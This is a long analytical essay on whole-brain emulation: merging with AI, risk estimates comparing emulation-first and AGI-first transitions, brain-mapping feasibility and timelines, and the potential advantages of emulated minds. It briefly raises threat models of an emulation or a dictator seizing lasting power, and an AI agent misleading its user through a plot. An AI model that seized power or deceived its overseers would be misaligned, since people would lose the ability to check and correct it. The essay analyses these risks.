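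Koene does not expect anyone to build a superintelligence that stays friendly forever, because he argues that a machine that can learn and adapt cannot have goals that never change. He would rather rely on a balance among minds of similar ability, as humans already do with one another. This is an argument for enhancing many people at once, since a single enhanced person would upset the balance. Carboncopies reports that Koene raised the possibility of a takeover by a single emulation.

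Koene sees a brain with electronic parts as only an intermediate stage. Mind Matters (2018) describes his plan to start by replacing small regions such as the hippocampus, which is involved in learning and memory. He thinks a person with an artificial hippocampus might be able to choose what to remember. But he also says living neurons will never react fast enough to keep up with an engineered brain, so a person who kept most of their neurons would still fall behind.

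The founders of brain-interface companies are more hopeful about keeping the biological brain. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain implants. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he says that humans confined other primates to small habitats and zoos once we became much cleverer than them, and that AI could do the same to us. He says Neuralink's long-term aim is "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". Teslarati quotes him as saying earlier that a fast enough connection to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". People would remain useful because they could work with AI as one system, and their being part of that system would keep it under control.

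Musk still gives this as Neuralink's purpose. He testified in court in April 2026 that the company's main long-term goal is AI safety, and that a closer connection between people and AI makes it more likely that AI will serve humanity, according to AIChief's *Neuralink's Long-Term Goal*, a short item based on reporting by The Verge. The company's present products are much more modest. Vance's *The Merge* describes the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and received an implant in January 2024. The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

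Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made a similar argument since 2017. Inc. Russia reports that he then expected people and machines to merge between 2025 and 2075, and regarded this as humanity's best chance of surviving alongside superintelligent AI. In January 2026 he and several co-founders launched Merge Labs, which plans to connect with neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company has $252 million in seed funding, some from OpenAI, and says it is thinking "in decades rather than years". If AI becomes dangerous within years, a merger that takes decades will not help people keep pace with it. Altman also wrote in 2017 that the merge had already begun, with phones, search engines and social media. Counting these makes his prediction easier to fulfil but gives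 little reason to think merging would protect people, because someone who depends on a phone does not control the company that runs its software.

In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) explains her move in July 2026 to Conduit, a company that wants to turn brain signals into text without surgery. She predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly communicate with AI by thinking, and that AI will feel like an extension of themselves instead of a colleague they struggle to keep up with. She imagines a morning in 2027 when she looks at some plots while wearing a headband. A model infers that the labels confuse her and instructs an AI agent to fix them. While she makes coffee, she thinks briefly about a lunch appointment, and the agent, without being asked, updates a chart she might want to show her guest.

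The interface in this scene lets her give instructions with very little effort. But the agent has been doing the research for more than a day, and she still has to read its results with an ordinary human brain. If it misled her in one of the plots, the headband would not help her notice. The headband solves some of Musk's usefulness problem, if her judgement improves the work, but to control the agent she has to understand and check what it has done.

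Tallinn doubted that people could keep pace with machines even as emulations. Carboncopies reports that he compared them to horses, which nobody could have helped much to compete with cars. Supporters of merging might reply that they want the human to control the machine, not compete with it. That works only while human control is an advantage, or at least no more than a small disadvantage. If it slows the system down, competitors who leave humans out will do better, just as emulations that gave up leisure would in the last section.

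People who favour merging also argue that the alternatives are worse. *Humanity's Next Leap* contends that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. It predicts that society will accept the risks of AI, and argues that humans will need to fuse with machines to keep a collective grasp on the world. Machine Heart's *Can We Outsmart AI by Uploading Our Minds?* reports an argument by Isaak Freeman, a former MIT doctoral student, that uploading is the only way for humans to keep pace. By contrast, Torres (2026) warns in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that many people are becoming used to a push to digitise the whole world, including humanity.

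### Two dangerous transitions

Developing emulations before more capable AI is worthwhile only if emulations reduce the risk from that AI's arrival by more than the risk they add.

Suppose, for illustration, that building AI first carries a 20 per cent risk of existential catastrophe and that the emulation transition carries a 5 per cent risk. If emulations come first, and r is the risk from AI that remains after humanity survives their arrival, the chance of surviving both transitions is 0.95 × (1 − r). For this to exceed the 80 per cent chance of surviving if AI comes first, r must be below 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 15.8 per cent. Emulations would have to reduce the original AI risk by about a fifth just to offset the danger they introduced.

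If emulated researchers halved the AI risk to 10 per cent, the total risk would be 14.5 per cent, which is an improvement. But if they mainly sped up AI development and raised the AI risk to 25 per cent, the total would be almost 29 per cent.

The case for emulation is stronger for people who are more pessimistic about AI. If AI carried a 50 per cent risk, emulations would only have to reduce it to about 47 per cent to justify their own 5 per cent risk. Someone who put the AI risk at 5 per cent could gain nothing from an equally dangerous transition first. 80,000 Hours similarly thinks work on emulation could be extremely valuable for someone who is pessimistic about other AI and believes the work would make emulation substantially more likely to come first.

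The calculation assumes that if AI comes first and goes well, it will also remove any danger from emulations. If it did not, both orders would involve two risks, and developing emulation first would look better. Emulation first would also look better if the emulated minds could agree to stop AI research permanently, since there would then be no second transition. Salamon mentions this as a possible outcome, but competition between groups of emulations would make such an agreement hard to enforce.

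### Learning dangerous things on the way

The argument so far assumes that an attempt to build an emulation will produce one. The essay mentioned earlier that calls emulation research net harmful disputes this. It accepts most of the protective case and says that a true human emulation would probably be worth its risks. But it argues that researchers would have to understand parts of the brain before they could emulate all of it, and that AI developers could use that partial knowledge immediately.

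On the essay's view, emulation research does harm at every stage until it succeeds completely, because progress would be uneven. Some kinds of neurons are easier to study than others, and the electrical signals that pass in milliseconds are easier to model than the chemical changes behind learning, which take hours or days. Researchers would solve the easy parts first and might stay stuck on the hard ones for years. A system that combined some of the brain's learning methods with ordinary AI could be powerful long before anyone could copy a whole person, and it would have no particular reason to share human values.

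Researchers might use machine learning to fill in the hard parts of an emulation, training the model until it behaves as a brain should. The author thinks this would make matters worse, because it is easier to find a component that works than one that works as the human brain does. The result might resemble a person for thirty seconds and then drift as its inhuman methods of learning took over. Leaving out the slow chemical changes would avoid revealing how the brain learns, but the emulation could not form new memories or concepts. Researchers could also try to keep the work secret, though the author doubts that such a large project could prevent leaks until it was finished.

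Koene and Sandberg took the opposing view at the Carboncopies workshop, that people could copy a brain without understanding its algorithms. The essay partly answers this by arguing that nobody could succeed by copying alone, because researchers need to test small pieces and find shortcuts. But it also concedes that some work might be safe or even helpful, especially mapping the connections between neurons without trying to work out how the brain learns. So the disagreement is partly about which kinds of research a project would need. Salamon thinks emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and admits that all three would also speed up brain-like AI. She is least certain about this part of her proposal.

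In a 2026 memo on whether donors should fund emulation, the author estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. The memo's estimates are rough. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped write the memo and drafted most of the appendices.

The memo assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3 per cent of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7 per cent of the world's annual spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21 per cent of a year, or about 0.8 days. Less and more generous assumptions give a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The 3 per cent figure is low partly because of the history of AI. The memo credits neuroscience with a strong influence on the original idea of neural networks and on the convolutional networks used to recognise images, but none on backpropagation, the standard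 method of training networks, or transformers, the design behind today's language models.

The essay's author agrees that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far, but thinks this is because neuroscience has not yet got very far. If so, its average past contribution to AI is a poor guide to what a project that came close to emulating a person would contribute. To allow for a sudden breakthrough, the memo assumes a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that would advance AI by five years, equivalent to speeding up progress by 10 per cent. Even then, $100 million would bring AGI forward by only a few days.

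These estimates do not show that a large and successful project would be safe. Under the illustrative risks used earlier, assume that a project raises emulation's chance of arriving first from zero to 10 per cent, and that emulations would halve the AI risk. In the one case in ten where the project succeeds, total risk falls from 20 per cent to 14.5 per cent, which is an average benefit of 0.55 percentage points across all ten cases. In the other nine, AI still arrives first, but its developers have whatever knowledge the project produced. If that knowledge raises the AI risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, the project does more harm than good. A $100 million project probably would not raise the risk that much, but it would also be very unlikely to give emulation a 10 per cent chance of arriving first.

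### Whether emulations would need a halt to AI

The memo's main objection to the protective case is that emulations would arrive too late. Its author expects AGI to come first, and expects developers to go on improving it unless someone stops them. By the time emulations were ready, other AI would do most intellectual work better and far more cheaply. The author thinks emulations could make an important difference only if governments agree to halt further AI development and maintain the halt until emulations arrive.

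On this view, earlier funding matters only if it gets emulations finished before a halt collapses. The memo assumes that the halt has the same chance, h, of collapsing each month, and that building emulations after AGI takes T months. If earlier research shortens this by Δ months, the chance that emulations arrive in time rises by about Δ × h × e^(−hT), which is the chance that the halt would have collapsed during the Δ months saved.

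The memo takes T to be 12 months and estimates that $100 million of funding would save about 0.3 months. If AGI is ten years away, for example, it assumes the whole field will spend $600 million by then and save two months, with the $100 million accounting for about 15 per cent of that saving. The saving is small because AI researchers working after AGI could repeat or replace most of the earlier work.

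Earlier funding helps most when a halt would last 12 months on average, which is as long as emulations take to build. The halt has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long, and finishing 0.3 months sooner raises the chance of success by about 0.9 percentage points. If the halt would last ten years on average, emulations would probably be ready in time anyway, and the gain falls to about 0.2 points. If it would last only two months on average, it would almost certainly collapse before emulations were ready, and the gain is about 0.04 points.

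Since the best case isn't guaranteed, the memo uses a gain of 0.3 percentage points. Its rough guesses are that there is about a 1 per cent chance that countries agree to a halt and emulations are useful, and that getting emulations in time would then reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points. Multiplying the three figures gives a reduction in existential risk of about three in a million for $100 million.

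The last two numbers are guesses, so the result is no more reliable than they are. It also depends on how much time earlier research could save. If it could shorten the work from 12 months to 6, the chance of finishing before the halt ends would rise from about 37 per cent to 61 per cent, assuming such a halt lasts 12 months on average. The author thinks such a saving is unlikely, because a major obstacle is discovering the brain's update rules, which may require help from AI close to human level.

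Salamon mentions another order of events that fits this prediction, in which a partly controlled AGI builds emulations, which then help design a more advanced AI. The emulations could then still be useful in the later, more dangerous stage. But people would be relying on a purpose-built AI to model human brains correctly, so they would have to solve part of the safety problem before the emulations could help with the rest.

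## The case that emulations will come too late to matter

Researchers tend to believe that the first AGI will not be an emulation, according to the online explainer *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI*. If another form of AGI comes first and soon settles humanity's future, emulations will arrive too late to displace or protect us. This view doesn't imply that humanity is safe, since purpose-built AI could still be disastrous.

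Whether emulations will come too late to matter depends on how long they take to develop, how soon AGI arrives, and how long after that humanity's future remains undecided.

### How much of a brain anyone can copy

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They compare progress on five species, and no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the brain's neurons at once in any of them. The table combines their figures with some from *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), by Max Schons, who led the work on their report.

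| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Recordings from living neurons | What the models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons | Crawl towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | About 80 per cent, roughly once a second | Control the eyes, hold position in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Most of the brain, but rarely cell by cell | Feed and groom |
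| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre | Up to one million neurons | Reproduce small parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre | Tiny samples from patients | Run with guessed wiring |

Researchers published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, after fifteen years of work, but nobody has emulated the worm yet. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, includes 136 of its 300 neurons and steers a simulated body in a realistic zigzag, but the model's synapses never change, so it can't learn. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe an attempt to predict the worm's neural activity with machine learning, using recordings from 284 worms. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Extending that to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

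Critics of emulation often cite the failure to emulate the worm, and Schons replies that the worm is hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. This makes the failure weaker evidence against emulation, but it also suggests that success with one species won't transfer easily to the next. Schons expects most species to need their own breakthroughs in method.

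Modellers are held back less by computing power than by a lack of data for setting each neuron's parameters, such as how strongly it responds to a signal and how quickly it recovers after firing. One chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, far more than a worm has. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, though far below real time. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. Nobody knows how closely the model's connections resembled those of a human brain.

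Recordings of brain activity are harder to obtain than wiring maps. Researchers can scan dead tissue as slowly as they like, but a living brain moves, and it tolerates only so much light and so many electrodes. The best optical methods record about a million cells 20 times a second, for a total of 20 million readings a second. Schons calculates that a whole human brain would require 17.2 trillion readings a second, almost a million times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

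They propose to get around this by learning, in small animals, how a neuron's structure predicts its activity. Researchers have already recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish for two hours and then scanned its brain. If modellers could derive reliable rules from enough paired recordings and scans, they could apply them to a scanned human brain whose activity nobody had fully recorded. Schons calls the method speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Human emulation probably requires this method or another way to make up for the missing recordings.

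### The fly that was called an upload

Emulation looks closest for the fruit fly. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model based on the wiring of the fly's brain. When the group sent artificial sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, the activity that spread from them roughly matched recordings from living flies. The model also reproduced single acts of feeding and grooming. But as Schons points out, the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not fly, court a mate or learn.

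In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of about 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, so that the model's activity moved the body. This was an advance on studying the neurons' firing alone, because a brain's outputs normally change what the animal senses next. Neuroscientists disputed the claim that the fly was an "upload."

They had good reason to be cautious, because lifelike movement is weak evidence that anyone has copied a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simZFish, a model of a larval zebrafish with a simplified network in which a single unit stands for many neurons. Its builders fitted it to recordings and behaviour without a complete wiring map, yet it can hold its position in moving water by sight, both in simulation and in a robot. A fly model could also walk convincingly without working the way a fly's brain does.

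An upload should also preserve some of the individual's traits. Even genetically identical flies differ in stable habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right, so a demanding test would be whether the upload turns the way the original fly did. The upload should also keep learning. Schons's list of minimum requirements includes activity-driven changes in wiring, hormones and other modulatory systems, and some non-neuronal cells. He knew of no model of any animal that met them all.

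The wiring data are improving faster than the models. On 3 September 2026 the journal *Cell* published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, covering 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* explains that it includes the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, still joined to the brain. Researchers can therefore trace a circuit from the eyes to the legs. A model of the brain alone needs a substitute for the last part of that route.

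The team cut the tissue into 66 pieces and imaged them with seven electron microscopes for about a year. Software assembled the images, and people corrected its mistakes. RedState's *Scientists Map the Male Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) reports that the team put the proofreading at 44 person-years. That is about half an hour per neuron. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the scientists want to map two species of fish next. The fly map shows how one animal's neurons were connected when it died, and modellers still have to find out what each connection does.

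### Scanning a human brain

A human brain has about 22 million times the volume of the male fly's nervous system. At the fly project's pace, one microscope would need more than 150 million years to scan a human brain. This estimate is too high, because the newest electron microscopes use many beams at once and are much faster, and because a fly's neurons are unusually fine.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo discussed in the last section, makes a more realistic estimate. It assumes that 20 of the faster microscopes could scan a mouse brain in about four years, which is 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years, or 190,000 microscopes running for a year. The memo puts the cost of a human scan with present methods at around $100 billion.

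Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper than electron imaging. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to around twenty times its original width, so that an ordinary light microscope can distinguish its parts. They can also stain particular proteins, which helps identify the type of each synapse. The best method of this kind has imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, so expansion is currently slower per microscope than electron imaging.

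The memo's hopeful estimate assumes that this preparation can be combined with a faster type of microscope, which already captures data 56 times as quickly but not yet at the necessary resolution. The combination would reduce the 900,000 microscope-years to about 16,000, at an estimated cost of roughly $4 billion. Nobody has built this combined system. Each extra round of staining would add to the time and cost, so the total also depends on how many proteins modellers turn out to need.

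A determined government might be able to build even 16,000 microscopes, since they would be fairly simple instruments, and by the memo's estimate one or two thousand people could process the tissue in a year. But the chemical preparation would still take several weeks, however much equipment was available. The scan also destroys the brain, so if researchers discovered afterwards that they had stained for the wrong proteins, they could not stain and scan it again. They would want to practise on at least one complete mouse brain first, and nobody has yet mapped one.

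Tracing the neurons used to look even harder. In a cubic millimetre of human brain, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the tracing software's errors. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. According to Schons, PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, cuts the human work about 80-fold. That would still leave a year's work for almost two million people, but further automation could plausibly make it manageable. Schons and the memo both predict that AI will remove most of this bottleneck.

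### What a scan of dead tissue leaves out

A perfect brain scan would show which neurons were connected and roughly how strongly, but not how those connections change with experience. Because scanning destroys the tissue, researchers can't scan the same synapse again later to see how it has changed.

Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and over days and weeks some disappear while new ones form. The memo notes that most existing models leave out these changes, so the models might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

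To discover the update rules, researchers need many examples of how a neuron of a known type, in a known state, changes when it receives known inputs. They could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and preserve them at different moments to see what had changed. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs. Each batch of neurons also takes one to three months to mature, and neurons in a dish may not learn as they would in a brain.

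Simulating the chemistry inside synapses is a possible alternative. It now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as an experiment, but one simulation reveals every intermediate step, and better algorithms could make it much cheaper. Working out the rules would also be largely a one-time expense, on the memo's assumption that most differences between people lie in their wiring. Small errors in the rules could still alter an emulation's character.

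Evidence from the worm suggests that wiring alone does not fully predict even fast neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers activated neurons with light and measured how others responded, testing 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring map predicted, because neurons also influence one another with chemicals released outside their synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these signalling molecules, and no simulation of the worm yet includes them.

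The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues more generally in *Everything and More* (2022) that optimism about emulation is misplaced. That optimism draws on computationalism, the theory that thinking is a kind of computation, and on progress in brain mapping. Mandelbaum argues that emulation is no more compelling than other far-fetched routes to superintelligence. He also defends the view that consciousness depends on biology.

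The doubt about feasibility bears directly on timing, unlike the doubt about consciousness, since an unconscious emulation could still do a job or seize power. Even if thinking is computation, much of it might happen in molecules inside cells, where a wiring map would miss it. This is the problem of scale separation again. The worm experiment shows that synapses alone are not enough, at least for a worm, but not that every level of detail would fail. Researchers could make progress by adding more and more chemistry to a model of a small animal and checking whether its behaviour stops improving.

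### When emulations and AGI might arrive

Schons thinks researchers could accurately emulate a fly or young fish within three to eight years, with around $100 million in funding. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human brain another 20 to 50, which might move the human date from the late 2040s to the late 2060s or the 2090s. He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many brains. Copying a particular person, as most of the protective proposals require, would come even later.

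Sandberg's median forecast for emulation is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI*. This is compatible with Schons's range but well after his optimistic date. The survey of digital-minds researchers described earlier also suggested that AGI would arrive first.

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, between 2031 and 2036. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. On either estimate, AGI would arrive more than a decade before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

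Slower AGI forecasts make it less certain that AGI will arrive before emulations. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and both use a demanding definition, under which AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

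Those dates are about the same as Schons's for emulation, so the memo goes too far in claiming essentially no overlap between the two sets of timelines. But they are median forecasts, whereas Schons's is optimistic and depends on earlier projects succeeding. Sandberg's median for emulation is still 14 years later than the experts' median for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. AGI is more likely to come first, though anyone who accepts the slow forecasts should allow some chance that emulation will.

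If AGI arrived tomorrow, it could speed up the remaining work on emulation enormously. The memo tries to estimate what would still take time:

- Discovering and testing the update rules would take 3–12 months, mostly because neurons have to mature.
- Scanning a mouse, emulating it and comparing its behaviour with the original's would take 2–4 months.
- Preparing and scanning a human brain and reconstructing its wiring would take another 2–4 months.

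Each step depends on the one before, so their durations add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo rounds the best case to about six months and gives more than twelve as realistic. Even six would require spending around $10 billion on equipment and getting everything right the first time. A cautious project would also test its methods on other species, such as monkeys, and watch a mouse emulation long enough to see whether it learned normally. I would treat the best case as close to a physical minimum, not as a schedule anyone should plan around.

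### Could emulation catch up?

Forecasts for brain mapping have already changed quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that human proofreading for a mouse wiring map would cost $7–21 billion and that the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks better tracing software, expansion microscopy and coloured protein "barcodes" that distinguish neighbouring neurons could cut this to about $100 million and five years. If so, the 2023 estimate was much too pessimistic about brain mapping, and AI may produce similar surprises before AGI arrives.

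Schons doubts that these gains will spread to the whole project, because so much of it involves handling tissue. Suppose 20 years of work remain and half of it consists of physical steps that AI can't accelerate. If AI did the other half ten times faster, the project would still take 11 years. If only a quarter were physical, it would take 6.5 years, which would bring Schons's date into the 2030s. The date therefore depends heavily on how much AI can reduce the number of experiments as well as the time spent analysing them.

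But the same AI would also speed up AI research, which is mostly digital. For emulation to overtake AGI, AI would have to help neuroscientists more than it helped its own developers, which seems unlikely unless progress in AI stalls or governments restrict it. Even an impressive plan for emulation could still arrive after AGI. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work*, a dialogue that includes Sandberg and the researcher Lisa Thiergart, discusses one ambitious proposal that the organiser called "huge if true", including whether barcoding neurons would hold it back.

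More money would probably help. The memo puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so a billion dollars would equal a decade or more of current spending. It adds that spending on the scale of AI, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, would bring emulation meaningfully closer. But a field of 500 people can't absorb such sums quickly, because new laboratories need years to hire and train people. According to the memo, a billion dollars would probably produce almost no useful result if AGI is less than five years away.

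Donors might also pay for the wrong things. Microscopes and mouse scans are easy to buy, but the update rules are the larger uncertainty, and hardly anyone is working on them. A mouse map would be of little use to an emulation project if it left out a protein that later proved essential. I think the case for funding is strongest for small animals. A few well-tested fly or fish emulations would show which details matter and whether forecasts about human emulation deserve any confidence.

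### What would be left to decide after AGI

Emulations that arrive after AGI are too late only if the important decisions have already been made. Suppose AGI arrives in 2032 and the first human emulation follows 18 months later. If an AI system or its owners gained irreversible control within a year, the emulation would make no difference. But if governments and companies spent a decade deciding how to live with AGI, emulations would exist for most of that time. Forecasts of when AGI and emulations will arrive don't establish which scenario is more likely.

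Emulations could exist for part of the transition without influencing it. If they cost as much as the memo expects, people might build only a few. Even a few could matter if they did something that people would not trust an AI to do. Whether emulations come too late to matter therefore depends partly on cost and trust, as well as timing.

Late arrival would also reduce the dangers of emulations, but not remove them all. If AI had already taken people's jobs, emulations would have few left to take. Bostrom's selfish emulation would find it harder to take over the world if more capable AI systems were already guarding against such attempts.

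Emulation could still make one person's rule permanent, even if it arrived after AGI. A dictator who had used AI to gain power might have himself emulated years later, and so never have to give up power. He could perhaps achieve much the same by instructing an AI to enforce his wishes after his death, in which case emulation would add little. But an emulated dictator could go on responding to events himself, and his supporters might find him easier to follow than a machine acting in his name. Preventing this would depend on whether the institutions that survived the arrival of AGI could stop anyone from holding power indefinitely.

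## How far emulated minds could exceed humans in creativity and problem-solving

Even an emulation that arrived in time would have to do valuable work better than people, at a price someone would pay. Creative work produces things that are both new and valuable, so neither a random string of notes nor a faithful copy of a Bach fugue qualifies.

Psychologists often divide the creative process into two phases. A mind first produces many ideas and then selects the most useful and novel ones (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*). Problem-solving is similar. A mathematician thinks of several routes to a proof and has to judge which one to spend the next month on.

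Emulation would increase the number of ideas a person could produce much more than it would improve their judgement of those ideas. An emulation's owner could speed it up and copy it, but it would have the same judgement as the original person. Suppose the quality of someone's ideas follows a bell curve. The best of 100 ideas is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than that person's typical idea, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.85 better. If the person's ratings correlate with true quality at only 0.5, the idea they rate highest out of 10,000 will average about 1.9 standard deviations better than their typical idea. A perfect judge would do slightly better with only 25 ideas.

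Having many ideas therefore helps most where checking them is easy and reliable. A computer can check a formal proof, so 10,000 attempts are worth making even if 9,999 fail. A new drug has to go through trials, which take just as long however fast its inventor thinks.

### What an emulation could do on its first day

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes four groups of advantages that digital minds might have over humans: better hardware, self-improvement, cooperation, and freedom from human handicaps. He points out that many of these depend on how easily someone can understand and modify the mind. A faithful emulation would start with only a few of them.

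| Possible advantage | On the first day | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | Yes, if the hardware allows it | |
| More working memory | No | Perhaps, with added neurons or connections |
| Better mental algorithms, new senses | No | Perhaps, if engineers understand the brain well enough |
| No boredom or fatigue | Partly, by restarting a rested copy | Yes, if engineers can remove their effects safely |
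| Rapid copying | Yes, if there is enough hardware | |
| Selfless cooperation | Only if the original was willing | Perhaps |
| Sharing skills | Only by copying the whole person | Perhaps, as separate modules |
| Freedom from bias | No | Perhaps |

Sotala notes that a mind running only 10 per cent faster than a human gains more than an extra month every year. But more hardware doesn't always mean more speed. Under Amdahl's law, a task runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast if a fraction f of it can be split among n processors. If f is 0.9, a thousand processors make the task 9.9 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast. Extra processors could let a redesigned mind consider more things at once, but a faithful emulation would have no use for them because it has only as many neurons as its original.

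Better algorithms could matter more than better hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. But the programmers who made those improvements understood the programs they were changing. Sotala expects self-improvement to be harder for uploads than for purpose-built AI, especially if people learn to copy brains before they understand them.

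He also discusses Yudkowsky's proposal for a new sense devoted to computer code. Our visual system recognises a blue object as blue under yellow or red light. A "codic cortex" would similarly recognise that two programs written in different ways do the same thing. A programmer with this sense might notice mistakes as easily as we notice a face. Nobody knows how to build a codic cortex or connect it to a brain that evolved without one.

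Copies of one person would not automatically cooperate well. The IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, published a review of Sotala's paper that suggests some self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine and notes that cooperation is imperfect even in ant colonies. The reviewer finds the case for large advantages reasonably strong, but says more work is needed to show that they are the kind that lead to runaway improvement or disaster.

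The human handicaps affect judgement most directly. People tend to answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Asked how much a company will grow, for example, they may report how fast it has grown so far. Sotala also discusses evidence that people adopt beliefs because they are socially useful and then look for reasons to support them. An emulated scientist would start with all these habits, and running at five times human speed could let her produce arguments for a mistaken theory five times as fast.

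An emulated mind might also start out worse than the original. The 2026 memo on whether emulation matters for the AI transition notes that drugs and small genetic differences measurably change how people think. According to the memo, getting the brain's update rules slightly wrong could produce someone who is effectively drunk or insane.

### Getting more from the same person

Shulman proposes two ways to make an emulation more productive without first understanding how its brain works.

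A superorganism could give each short task to a fresh copy of an emulated worker at her peak, then delete the copy. To find that peak, the operator regularly saves the emulation's state and notes when she was working best. If the work requires background knowledge, the emulation first reads the relevant material, and the operator saves a new snapshot to use for all the remaining subtasks. The copies don't have to sleep and don't get bored. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

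He describes the gain as a one-time multiplier that makes every hour as good as the person's best hour but does not improve that best hour. The approach also suits some kinds of work much better than others. If a copy debugs a program for forty minutes and leaves a good note, little of value is lost when it is deleted. But a researcher who spends years on one problem remembers which approaches felt promising and which results looked odd, and much of this never reaches her notes.

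Shulman's other method is to try different training techniques on groups of copies, using thousands or even millions of copies in total, and then give every group the same tests. The best performers become the template for the next generation, and the operator deletes the rest. Experimenters could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help.

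Testing learning techniques on identical copies of an emulation could be a much more powerful way to study education than anything available now, because school trials have to compare different children. The gains could also compound. If each round improved performance by 5 per cent, twenty rounds would make the emulation about 2.7 times as good. Some techniques would help only the person they were tested on, but Shulman thinks others would also work for unrelated emulations.

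The experimenters would still need a good test for choosing among copies. They could easily measure how fast a copy learns algebra, but the value of a scientist's ideas may take decades to become clear. If they selected for exam results, they would get emulations that were good at exams but not necessarily at coming up with valuable ideas. They would also have to retest the top scorers, since the best result among a thousand copies may be partly due to luck.

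### The speed explosion

In principle, emulations could also build the hardware that makes them faster. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, presents an argument that goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose human-level designers run on the computers they design and need two years of thinking to double those computers' speed. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds four, so in theory speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year.

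Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. Sotala mentions a more immediate obstacle, the time needed to build the computers. If manufacturing each new generation takes six months of clock time, however fast the designers think, four doublings take 5.75 years, including two years of manufacturing. After that the designers need very little time, but speed still cannot double more than once every six months. That would be extraordinarily fast progress, but other people would have time to notice it.

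Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, so in his terms an emulation that runs a thousand times faster has not become more intelligent. He calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if improving the method yields more intelligent systems. Brain emulation does not obviously qualify, because making an accurate copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent. Chalmers thinks emulations could still lead to greater-than-human intelligence by running on faster hardware or in large clusters, by being modified, or by helping researchers understand how brains think.

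Even a method that can be extended may run into diminishing returns. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence allows only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21 per cent.

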